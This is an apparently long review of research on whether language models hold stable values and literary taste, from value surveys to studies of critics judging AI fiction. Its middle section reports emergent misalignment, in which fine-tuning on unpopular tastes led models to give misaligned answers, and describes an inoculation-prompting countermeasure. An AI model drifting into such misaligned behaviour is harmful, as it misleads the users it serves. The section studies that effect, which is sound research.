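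Even when models were free to choose a topic or activity, their apparent interests depended on the form of the invitation. When the researchers told models that they had free time and could write about anything, another model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative". Memory and attention were the most common topics. The models' interests looked much the same in these essays, but diverged when the models also had a web browser and could run code. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

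### Values in ordinary conversations

Researchers can also look for values in conversations that nobody designed as a test. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), researchers at Anthropic began with 700,000 conversations between users and Claude, and kept about 308,000 in which the answer called for subjective judgement. A language model then identified 3,307 values in Claude's responses. Practical and intellectual values such as helpfulness and transparency were among the most common. Claude usually supported the values that users expressed, and strongly resisted them in about 3% of the conversations.

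Many of the values Claude expressed depended on the subject. It tended to emphasise "healthy boundaries" in advice about relationships and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. A person with settled values would also mention different ones in different situations, so this is not the kind of instability that sceptics have in mind. But the overall frequencies partly reflect what users asked about. To find out whether Claude holds one value more strongly than another, researchers need cases in which the two conflict.

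A second study from 2025, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, created such conflicts deliberately. The researchers used the values from *Values in the Wild* to generate more than 300,000 requests that set two legitimate principles against each other, and gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Their responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's models gave more weight to efficiency. Strong disagreement often pointed to a contradiction or ambiguity in the model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave.

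All 12 models received identically worded requests, so the wording alone can't explain why they differed. This is a problem for the strongest sceptical view, that there is nothing in the model to measure. It does not rule out the weaker view that different requests might have produced a different order of priorities.

### When the format changes the answer

The best evidence for the sceptical view comes from studies that present the same subject in different formats. Khan and colleagues gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They varied the order of the answer options and whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey. A researcher could therefore match the same model to a different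 country just by changing the layout of the questions.

The study also looked for values that the models did not state directly. GPT-4o rewrote job cover letters to express opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the five models rated them. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on the models' preference between long-term and short-term thinking (0.77), but almost none on their attitude to hierarchy (0.015). A test of a single value can therefore make models look either very stable or very unstable.

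People's survey answers also change with the format, and Khan and colleagues based the changes they tested on research into this. However, they compared the effects on models' answers to differences between countries. It would be fairer to compare them to the effects of the same changes on people's answers. People's preferences may also be less settled than survey researchers assume, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue about the raters whose choices are used to train these models.

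Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values that models express in short and long answers. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should disclose her health status publicly. For the short answers, models chose between two actions, each with a list of associated values. Choosing disclosure, for example, counted as favouring honesty and courage over privacy and independence. An algorithm designed to rank players in team games converted these choices into a score for each of 301 values. For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with the values they preferred. Values that appeared earlier scored higher.

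The two sets of scores correlated only weakly in five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The correlation was somewhat stronger in the tuned versions than in the base models, so tuning appears to make values slightly more consistent. Scores from answers with 5 arguments differed from those with 10 or 20. Consistency was generally lower on public issues, such as crime and automation, than on everyday dilemmas.

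The weak correlation does not necessarily mean that the models' values changed. Choosing an action is different from deciding which argument to put first, and GPT-4o had to identify the values in the long answers. Random error in either measurement also lowers the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

If the true correlation were 0.6 and both measures had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be 0.3. The result is stronger evidence against short tests than against the idea that models have values. Whatever the cause, a researcher who knows which actions a small model chooses can't predict which values it will emphasise in a longer answer.

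### Whether tastes and values hang together

Training experiments can also test whether a model's tastes and values belong to a single character. If they do, training that changes its tastes should change its values too.

Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless answers that expressed unpopular tastes in subjects such as music and architecture. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers to a standard set of test questions 15.9% of the time on average. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on a narrow task makes the model's behaviour worse in general. Training on a control dataset of equally forceful answers that expressed popular tastes produced notably fewer misaligned answers. Unpopular tastes still had the effect when expressed mildly or explained at length.

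Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, repeated the experiment with three training runs for each dataset. In one example, a user asks what music the model likes, and the model replies "Out-of-tune recorder solos". Unpopular tastes again caused misalignment, and popular ones did not. Woodruff worked on both studies, so this was not an independent replication.

*Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, reports a further test. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned. This is well below Woodruff's figure, and the test used a stricter definition of misalignment than Tan and colleagues did. Training on scatological preferences gave a similar rate of 4.5%. Taste may therefore have no special connection with morality, and training on any answers that a normal assistant would not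 give could have a similar effect.

There is some evidence of a closer connection. Before the experiment, Woodruff had noticed that models trained on medical misinformation, lies or cheating tended to express unpopular tastes. But the experiment's training data included tastes that those misaligned models had expressed, so a set of unpopular tastes chosen independently might have a weaker effect.

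Tan and colleagues separated unpopular tastes from misalignment by adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to each training example and removing it before testing. The resulting model still had unpopular tastes but gave far fewer misaligned answers. They suggest that strange tastes in the training data normally act as evidence of bad intentions, which makes the model more malicious in general, and that training changes the model less when the instruction already accounts for those intentions.

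This explanation fits the idea that training selects a character from the many that a model learned in pretraining. It also means the link between taste and value depends on what the model infers from its training data. Commenters on Woodruff's note suggested testing which character the model infers, for example by training it to express the same tastes with embarrassment or to hold unpopular opinions that are not immoral. A model that had become contrarian should respond differently from one that had become malicious.

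These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on extreme examples. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, studied a much milder preference and used DPO. The "value" in their title is a model's expectation of success, not a moral value. They first wrote 300 conversations in which a model had to rewrite paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash. They then took the difference between the activity inside Qwen3 8B, a tuned model, just before and just after the text satisfied the rule, and called this direction the value axis. Pushing the activity towards higher value made the model more confident and less likely to change its approach to a mathematics problem.

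The researchers trained 50 copies of the model, each to choose a particular word from a short list. The target word had the highest internal value in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. Another word still had the highest value in most trials, so the signal is a poor guide to which word the training rewarded. Artificially raising the value of a word in the user's list also did not make the model choose it more often. The axis apparently measures the model's confidence in what it is writing more than the appeal of the options.

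Even so, this small preference affected how the models wrote code. When Jiang and colleagues told the models to use their preferred words as names in computer programs, the programs became shorter and contained fewer explanatory comments. Control words had no such effect. A preference for a word can evidently change how confidently a model does an unrelated task, but this does not show that it changes the model's moral values.

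Researchers at Stanford came closer to addressing that question in a small experiment. They used DPO to tune four copies of Qwen2.5 0.5B, each on about 600 choices by raters from one country: the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico. The choices came from everyday conversations in the PRISM dataset that didn't involve political or moral topics. They then compared each copy's answers to opinion questions with survey results from the four countries.

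No copy was closer to or further from the opinions of its own raters' country by a statistically reliable amount. The American and British copies were slightly closer, by about 0.02 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, and the Chilean and Mexican copies were slightly further away. The copies also differed slightly in style. For example, the American copy used more colons and the British one more question marks. But a classifier that used 22 such features identified which of these two had written a text only 52.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

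The model was tiny and the datasets were small, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. Other research suggests that apparently neutral data can carry a leaning if a model with a strong leaning wrote it, or if someone selected it for that purpose, as with the preference pairs that made models sycophantic. Ordinary raters' choices probably carry a much weaker signal.

### Which measurements predict behaviour

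Utilities measured from forced choices have partly predicted how models answer open questions. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only 36.6% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly on new forced choices rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. However, its open answers then matched its highest utility only 30% of the time, compared with 36.6% before the training.

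A model's answer about which painting to save is still only a statement, and models' statements have been a poor guide to their actions. Wang and colleagues cite Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), who found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their chosen actions, and Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that different models stated almost the same values but often behaved differently. They also cite Zhou and Ackerman (2026), who tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. That result is harder to interpret, because a model may not expect to receive what someone promises it.

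Forced choices therefore predict other forced choices well, and they predict the open answers of large models moderately well. Surveys and professed values are worse predictors. Observing which tasks a model takes on measures its actions rather than its words, but only in situations where it has a choice. A model that avoids tedious work when it can may still do that work well when it is the only task a user gives.

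## Reading a model's literary taste from its ratings and choices

Researchers study a model's literary taste by looking for patterns in its judgments, since critics can reasonably disagree about a story and there are no correct answers to check them against. Some test whether the model ranks the same stories in the same order each time, and others damage a good passage and see how far its score falls. Researchers can also ask the model to choose from a list of story features, or to judge the same text under different authors' names.

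### Scoring the same stories repeatedly

Otsuka (2025), in *Subjective Evaluation Profile Analysis of Science Fiction Short Stories*, had six models score ten stories out of 100 in seven separate sessions on one day. Otsuka prompted each model to act as a literary critic and consider structure, originality, emotional and aesthetic resonance, and overall quality. The prompt did not specify what makes a story good, so that any preferences would be the model's own.

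Otsuka measured consistency with Cronbach's α, which is close to 1 when the sessions agree and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If scores vary by a similar amount in every session, then

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of sessions and r is the average correlation between two of them. Google's NotebookLM gave the same verdicts every time (α = 1.00), followed by Grok 3 (0.96), Claude Sonnet 4 (0.89), OpenAI's o3 (0.81), GPT-4.5 (0.69) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.35).

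These figures measure the reliability of a model's average over seven sessions, and a single session is less reliable. Claude's α of 0.89 corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.55 between sessions. For Gemini the average correlation was 0.10, so one session was almost no help in predicting the next.

Consistency may also depend more on the product than on the model. NotebookLM is a research tool that runs on Gemini models, so the most and least consistent critics came from the same model family. Otsuka acknowledges that a service may store and reuse earlier answers, which would make it look perfectly consistent.

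Low consistency is just as ambiguous, because the prompt forbade ties and required at least ten points between the best and worst story. The stories' average scores ranged only from 80.0 to 87.8. A model that would otherwise have scored them about equally still had to rank them, so its ranking might have changed each time. The same model could be consistent about stories that differ more in quality.

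Otsuka then used principal component analysis to look for a few patterns that account for most of the variation in the 42 sets of scores. Four components covered 76.3% of it. That figure is high partly because there were only ten stories, which allow at most nine components. Four would cover 44% even if all nine were equally important, and four components of random scores would cover more. NotebookLM's one set of verdicts, counted seven times, also makes up about 55% of the first component.

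The scores fell into five clusters, although four fitted slightly better by one of the two methods used. All seven Grok sessions fell into one cluster, while those of Claude and o3 were spread over several. Otsuka compares the models to human schools of criticism. The comparison suits Grok fairly well, but it suits Claude and o3 less well because their clusters changed between sessions.

Otsuka also claims that the method reveals values shaped by human feedback, but the experiment can't support this. It included no untuned model for comparison, so Grok's stable ranking could have come from pretraining, instruction tuning or the way its developer runs the service. The stories are a further problem because GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 helped to write them, and Claude translated them all from Japanese into English. Otsuka excluded both models from the judging, but three of the six judges came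 from the same two developers and may have favored the prose. Because one model translated all the stories, they may also differ too little in style to reveal much about the judges' taste in style.

### Damaging good prose

Scoring texts repeatedly can show that a model ranks them consistently, but not which qualities it rewards. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) studied those qualities in two steps. First, DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, rated 30 texts from six tiers, ranging from the openings of famous novels down to anonymous forum posts. It put 24 of them in the right tier. The news reports scored lower than the novels even though they were harder to read by standard formulas, so difficult prose did not automatically score well.

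The reasoning contained the model's *stated criteria*, the qualities given as reasons for its verdicts. These included craft and depth and, often for the best texts, precise vocabulary. A model's *operative criteria* are the qualities that change its scores. To find these, Moëll took passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell and damaged each in six ways. In the opening of Morrison's *Beloved*, for example, simplifying the vocabulary turned "spiteful" into "mean" and "venom" into "anger". DeepSeek R1 rated every version five times, and a second model, Alibaba's QwQ, rated each once.

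| Damage to the passage | Points lost out of 10, DeepSeek R1 | Points lost out of 10, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Uniform short sentences | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

Simplifying the structure lowered DeepSeek's scores nearly seven times as much as simplifying the vocabulary, although the model's comments had often praised vocabulary. Removing the voice caused the second-largest drop of any single change, even though voice differed least between the top and bottom tiers among the five qualities that the model scored separately. These results are averages, and the effects differed greatly between authors. A generic voice lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by only 0.4, while Fitzgerald's fell most with simpler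 structure (6.2 points).

QwQ's results show how noisy a single run can be. It deducted fewer points for all the damage together than for the generic voice alone, partly because one of its five voice ratings failed. Similarly, DeepSeek's first run showed no loss for vocabulary, and the small loss appeared only when Moëll repeated the experiment.

A more basic problem is that some types of damage were more severe than others. Replacing a few words with simpler synonyms leaves most of a passage unchanged, while rewriting it in a generic voice changes nearly every phrase. The vocabulary result may therefore mean only that a small change has a small effect. Moëll had no human ratings of the same versions, which could have shown whether readers also consider the simpler words a minor loss. Without them, the experiment shows which edits lowered the score but not how much weight the model gives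 each quality.

### Famous texts

DeepSeek may also have been scoring reputations. It named the author or the work in 6 of its 30 pieces of reasoning, all of them about texts in the top two tiers. When it read Orwell's essay "Shooting an Elephant", it wrote that it recognised the author immediately, then promoted the piece from journalism to literature. The four novels it identified averaged 9.5 out of 10, while the one novel it did not identify, James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, received 8.

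Moëll tried to separate fame from quality by writing five new passages in the novelists' styles. Over five runs, the originals averaged 9.3 and the imitations 7.8. But the imitations were probably worse, as Moëll concedes, so the gap can't be attributed to recognition alone. The imitations' scores ranged from 5.8 for the Ishiguro to 9.0 for the Morrison, which suggests that the model was responding to something in the prose.

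Moëll also argues that a model scoring by reputation would have kept giving high marks to the damaged versions. But damage makes a passage harder to recognise, which weakens this argument. The opening of *Beloved* is still easy to recognise when the house is "mean" instead of "spiteful", but less so when someone has rewritten the whole paragraph. A model that scored only by fame could therefore also lower its scores slightly for simpler words and sharply for a generic voice. Moëll recommends repeating the experiment with accomplished writers who are not famous, which would largely remove the problem.

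### Adding ornament to plain prose

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, ran the opposite experiment and added literary trappings to a text that had none. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes his tests on OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. He started with three flat sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then rewrote them with words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate the literary quality of each version out of ten.

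The most extreme versions meant almost nothing. One began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash", and the models rated it highly. Heilig found that they consistently scored such nonsense above plainer versions, even with reasoning turned on. Inserting nonsense into an argument could also raise or lower the models' assessment of it.

This result can be reconciled with Moëll's finding that vocabulary hardly matters, because the two experiments started with texts of very different quality. Moëll removed a few unusual words from passages with many other strengths, while Heilig added many unusual words to sentences with no other strengths, so a model had little else to reward. A model that treats any sign of literary effort as evidence of quality would produce both results.

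The result also fits the explanation that "eyeball kicks" appear in AI fiction because training rewards phrases that sound literary at a glance. Developers increasingly use models to judge other models' work, so a model with this taste could pass it on. According to The Star, Heilig found that the effect could persist through several versions in this way.

It is unclear whether this taste is peculiar to models, because the reported tests do not include human ratings. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved in the work, doubted that people are very different. Human readers who expect difficult writing to be good might also rate a sentence highly when they can't follow it.

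After publishing a similar experiment in August 2025, Heilig noticed GPT calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them, though it could also have learned them from ordinary training data. Either way, published test sentences are no longer a clean test because a model may recognise them.

### Choosing from a list of story features

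A model's rating depends on both what it likes and how well it can read. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the preference by asking models to choose instructions for a story they would not have to write. The researchers wrote 200 instructions, called constraints, with 50 each for style, events, characters and setting. One event constraint has a character return home after years abroad, seeking the peace they once knew. In the main condition, six models each chose 20 constraints from the full list, which appeared without category labels and in a new random order each time.

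Over 2,880 trials, the models chose style constraints 1.67 times as often as event constraints. They chose character and setting constraints only slightly more often than event constraints, at 1.10 and 1.05 times the rate. A typical choice of 20 constraints would therefore include about seven for style, compared with five under random selection. Within style, the models favoured tone and mood and mostly avoided instructions to write like a particular author. For settings, they preferred cities and the connected present day, and tended to avoid the distant past and enchanted places.

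Jung and colleagues also varied the instructions, asking every model to aim for technical quality in some trials and for unconventional stories in others. The preference for style hardly changed. When asked for unconventional stories, models chose somewhat fewer event and character constraints and favored everyday settings less. The stability of the style preference is useful evidence because changing the format has often altered models' answers about values, but every version of the instructions asked models to choose from the same list.

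The researchers describe the differences between models as modest, though GPT-4.1 chose style constraints 64% more often than Gemini did. The models differed most over content. GPT-5, for instance, chose events that realign a relationship between characters more than three times as often as Claude did.

The preference for style may partly reflect the task. Models had to choose 20 constraints and analyse how compatible they were. Many event constraints describe a specific situation, such as a space station where gravity responds to emotion, or a rumour that destroys a city's founding story during a festival. Several of these are hard to fit into one story, but a melancholy tone can fit most plots. A model with no preference for style might therefore choose more style constraints to make the set compatible. Asking models to choose one constraint from each of several pairs that differ only in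 category would test this.

A model's choice of constraints also doesn't show what it would reward as a critic or do as a writer, and Jung and colleagues leave the link to written stories for later work. They suggest that models favour style because models handle the form of language better than long plots. If so, the selections reflect ability as well as taste, although the method was meant to avoid this. It is also unclear whether seven style constraints out of 20 is unusual, because there are no choices by novelists or readers from the same list for comparison.

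### Changing the author's name

Another way to control for quality is to keep the text the same and change only what the critic is told about who wrote it. Haverals and Martin (2026) did this in *The Human-Authorship Halo* with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of the exercises in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which of the two versions better matched the named style. Some saw no authors' names, some saw the correct names, and some saw the names swapped.

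| Labels shown | People who chose GPT-4's version | Models that chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Both groups favoured whichever text carried the human label. Haverals and Martin measure this bias as the difference between the last two rows, which is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for models.

The logistic rule behind the Bradley–Terry model gives another way to compare them. Suppose GPT-4's version has an advantage q of its own, and a human label adds h to a text's appeal relative to an AI label. Then

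P(GPT-4's version chosen) = σ(q − h) with correct labels, and σ(q + h) with reversed labels

where σ is the logistic function. The results give an h of 0.28 for people and 0.72 for models, so the label counted for about two and a half times as much with models. For people, the same numbers predict that 54.7% would choose GPT-4's version without labels, very close to the actual 55.3%. For models the prediction is 46.5%, a little below the actual 49.4%.

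All 13 models showed a larger bias than people did on average. It was weakest in Llama 4 Maverick and strongest in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The original labels named Queneau, whose reputation might have influenced the results, so Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with an "award-winning AI" against an unnamed human. The bias stayed about the same size. In a second study, 14 models judged versions written by all 14, and the bias was 25.8 points.

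Recognition is less of a problem here than in Moëll's experiment. A model that knew Queneau's book could have recognised his version, but a false label would then have been less likely to change its verdict.

The most revealing case is the lipogram, an exercise that bans the letter "e". GPT-4's attempt contained nine e's. Models chose it 28.9% of the time when they knew a machine had written it, and 63.9% of the time when it was labeled as human-written. One model praised it for avoiding the letter throughout. People chose it less often when it had the human label (18.2%, compared with 38.7%), though only about 30 people were in each condition.

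The models also had to explain their choices, which gave Haverals and Martin a second way to compare the criteria the models stated with the ones they used. In the second study, they paired each model's explanation under correct labels with its explanation of the same two texts under reversed labels. The verdict changed in 32.5% of 5,846 pairs. The 25.8-point bias implies that roughly 29% of verdicts moved towards the text labelled human and 3% moved away from it, so some of the changes must be due to chance.

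In 96% of the cases where a model changed its verdict, at least one criterion that had supported one text now supported the other. For example, Queneau's translator wrote the Cockney exercise in heavy phonetic spelling. Models described this as a deep commitment to the accent when the text was attributed to a person and as nearly incomprehensible when it was attributed to a machine. Arguments about rule-following went from supporting one text to supporting the other in 30.1% of the pairs where a model made them both times, compared with 9.0% for arguments about clarity.

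The models' explanations unsurprisingly agree with their choices, because the models wrote them after choosing. But a criterion that supports whichever text has the human label can't have decided the verdict. Anyone who infers a model's taste from its written criticism, as Otsuka partly does by counting the words in each model's comments, risks collecting justifications instead.

Haverals and Martin suggest that preference tuning helps explain the bias, because it teaches models to treat human judgement as the standard. They did not test this. Raters, however, normally compare two unsigned answers, both written by models, so their choices can't directly teach a model to prefer human work. Tuning could still produce the bias indirectly, through a general habit of deferring to people. But pretraining text contains many disparaging remarks about machine writing, and those might be enough to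 explain the bias on their own.

The method also covers only part of literary taste. It measures how much a label changes a model's judgement about whether a text matches a style, but not which writing the model rates highly when it has no information about the author.

### Isolating the effect of preference tuning

All of these experiments used finished models, so none can show which stage of training produced the taste. Researchers could investigate this by giving the same test to checkpoints of one model saved after pretraining, instruction tuning and preference tuning. OLMo and Tülu 3 are suitable because their developers have released such checkpoints.

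The texts should be unpublished passages by skilled but little-known writers, with altered versions that readers judge to be about equally damaged. Each checkpoint would compare an original with a damaged version, in both orders. A base model may not follow a request for a score out of ten, but researchers can show it a few completed comparisons and then measure the probability it gives to "A" and "B" as the next token. The same format works for later checkpoints.

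Let D be a checkpoint's average preference for the original, measured as the log of the odds. The change in D between the instruction-tuned and preference-tuned copies is not yet the effect of raters' choices, because more training of any kind might make a model better at the task. The experiment therefore needs a control copy, trained for just as long on the same pairs of answers but with the chosen and rejected labels assigned at random:

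effect of the choices = (D after real choices − D before) − (D after random choices − D before)

If simplified structure had a D of 1.0 before tuning, 1.8 after tuning on the raters' real choices and 1.2 after tuning on random ones, the raters' choices would account for a difference of 0.6. Researchers would have to repeat the training several times to know whether that difference was more than chance.

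Having the original raters judge the same passages would help show whether the model simply learned their preference or amplified it. The human-authorship bias could be tested in the same stages, by changing the authorship labels instead of damaging the passages. If the base model already favours the human label as strongly as the finished model does, the bias did not come from preference tuning.

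## How expert and lay readers judge what models write

Ordinary readers have often preferred AI-written texts to human ones, while critics and writing teachers have usually preferred the human ones, sometimes by a wide margin. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) described these conflicting results and tried to explain them. The explanation matters for preference tuning because the kind of reader who most likes a model's style is a clue to whose choices produced it.

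The best-known result in the models' favour is Porter and Machery's (2024) study of poetry. They had ChatGPT 3.5 write short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky. In one experiment, 696 people rated five poems by the poets and five by the model on a seven-point scale. The AI poems scored about one point higher for overall quality, and every AI poem scored higher than every human poem. The model clearly led on all of the 14 qualities rated except originality. Porter and Machery suggest that people who seldom read poetry prefer the AI poems because these are easier to understand.

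Two studies from the same year that used expert judges found the opposite. In *Art or Artifice?*, Tuhin Chakrabarty and four co-authors took 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 write stories from the same plots. Professors of creative writing, literary agents and trained authors answered 14 yes-or-no questions about the creativity of each story. By Marco and colleagues' count, they favoured the AI story in 2% of comparisons. In *Pron vs Prompt*, six editors, scholars and writing instructors rated film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron and by GPT-4. They favoured the GPT-4 synopses 13% of the time.

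### A separate model for each reader

Marco and colleagues reanalysed five existing datasets, including those from the two expert studies. Together, the five datasets contain 1,471 short texts and judgements from 101 readers.

| Dataset | Texts (AI / human) | Human writers | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLM | 61 / 61 | Average writers | 68 business students |
| HANNA | 960 / 96 | Average writers | 10 crowdworkers |
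| Confederacy | 60 / 5 | Writing students | 10 literature students |
| Pron vs Prompt | 120 / 60 | Patricio Pron | 6 critics |
| TTCW (*Art or Artifice?*) | 36 / 12 | *New Yorker* authors | 7 critics and writers |

The researchers measured 17 features of every text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, range of topics and variation in emotional tone. For each reader, they took every pair of texts that the reader had scored differently and calculated the difference in each feature. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict from these differences which text the reader had scored higher. The result is much like a reward model for a single reader, except that its inputs are 17 named features.

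Marco and colleagues began with the idea that a reader's overall judgement is a weighted sum of features:

U(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₇x₁₇

Here x₁ to x₁₇ are the text's features and the weights w describe the reader's priorities. But random forests predicted readers' choices better than a logistic regression based on such a sum, probably because how much a reader values one feature depends on the others. The researchers therefore replaced the weights with each feature's importance, which is how much it helped the trees separate higher-scoring texts from lower-scoring ones.

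A clustering algorithm sorted the readers into two groups using only how important each textual feature was to their judgments. One group was mostly business students and crowdworkers, the other was mostly critics and writers, and the literature students were split between them. The important features for the mostly lay group were readability, variety of vocabulary, and sentence length and complexity. For the mostly expert group, they were range of themes, sentence rhythm, variety of rhetorical devices, and how feeling changes through the text.

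Marco and colleagues inferred whether each group wanted more or less of a feature from the texts it favoured, because a feature's importance does not show this. The AI synopses that business students tended to prefer had longer sentences and a more varied vocabulary, but scored as easier to read. The human texts that critics preferred were less cheerful on average and varied more in emotional tone, and their neighbouring sentences were less similar in meaning.

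These profiles would explain the conflicting results, but no dataset includes both lay readers and experts, so the differences between the groups may come from the texts they read or the tasks they had. Business students compared a small fine-tuned model with average writers, while critics compared GPT-4 with an accomplished novelist. The type of text can't be the whole explanation, because the students and the critics both read film synopses and still fell mostly into different clusters.

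The critics and the business students also answered different questions. The critics' questions came from theories of creativity. The students rated five qualities, two of which were readability and understandability, and Marco and colleagues added the five ratings together. Readability was therefore likely to predict the students' totals whatever their taste in fiction.

Another problem with the critics' profile is that Pron's synopses and GPT-4's hardly overlapped on the measured features, so anything that distinguished Pron would help predict the critics' scores. Even if the critics preferred his work for its ideas, the random forests could still have given weight to his sentence rhythm. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their results show associations, not causes.

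*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) illustrates how much scoring criteria can matter even when the readers stay the same. Three undergraduates in Korean language and literature scored 6 essays by school students and 24 by language models against 16 criteria. The model essays averaged 71.8 points out of 100, and the school students' essays averaged 53.4. Spelling and suitably formal language accounted for 44.7% of the gap, because nearly all the model essays received full marks for both. The school students had the highest average for creative content and for natural Korean phrasing, although the readers agreed little when scoring these criteria. A different scoring sheet could have narrowed the gap considerably, which supports the sceptical view that a test's results depend on how researchers ask the question.

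### Giving both groups the same excerpts

To separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the texts, researchers need to show experts and lay readers the same texts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) did this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, using imitations of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual graduate degree in creative writing. The writers received 20 excerpts by an author, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a scene, then wrote the scene in that style in up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

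In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the copy to reproduce the passage from its summary. They left out of the training data the passage that the writers were imitating.

The same 28 writers and a group of 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without being told who had written them. The writers never judged their own work. In some comparisons, participants chose the better-written excerpt, and in others they chose the one closer in style to the original, which they could see.

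| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio | AI chosen | Fine-tuned GPT-4o: odds ratio | AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| MFA-trained, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI excerpt. The ratios make the preferences look stronger than they are, because they compare the odds of choosing the AI excerpt with the odds of choosing the human one. When readers must choose one of the two, each of these odds is the reciprocal of the other. If p is the chance that a reader chooses the AI excerpt, then

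odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²

A ratio of 8.16 therefore means that readers chose the AI excerpt 74% of the time, not 89%. The researchers estimated the percentages for the fine-tuned model, and those for the prompted models follow from the formula. The experts chose the human excerpt less than three times as often as the one from a prompted model, though Chakrabarty and colleagues describe this as a six- to eightfold preference for human writing.

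Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report the same experiment with an earlier group of 131 lay judges. They give the majority verdict on each pair, which also makes the experts' preference look stronger. The majority of experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of the quality comparisons with prompted models. Three independent readers who each chose the human excerpt 73.5% of the time would produce almost the same result.

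The experiment avoids the main weakness of Marco and colleagues' comparison because experts and general readers judged the same excerpts and answered the same question. Experts rejected the prompted models' writing, while general readers slightly preferred it. But the general readers hardly agreed with one another, so their 57% is an average of very mixed choices.

The judges' explanations also fit the two reader profiles. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations and paid more attention to voice, imagery and what a narrator's perspective revealed. They disliked passages that explained what the characters' actions had already shown.

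### What experts object to

After fine-tuning, the experts preferred the AI excerpts on both questions. The fine-tuned copies started from GPT-4o, one of the prompted models the experts had rejected, so their earlier complaint seems to have been more about the models' default style than about what the models can write. Across the 30 authors, the amount of training text had almost no relation to how often readers preferred the AI, even though Tony Tulathimutte had published only two books and Haruki Murakami's copy trained on 22. If the copies had been learning to write well from scratch, more books should have helped.

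Pangram, an AI detector, identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts were much less likely to choose prompted excerpts that the detector rated more likely to be machine-written, but general readers were not. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of this effect among experts and no longer had a significant role after fine-tuning. Three measured features, including clichés, accounted for about a quarter of the effect, so most of what the experts disliked about recognisably AI prose remains unidentified.

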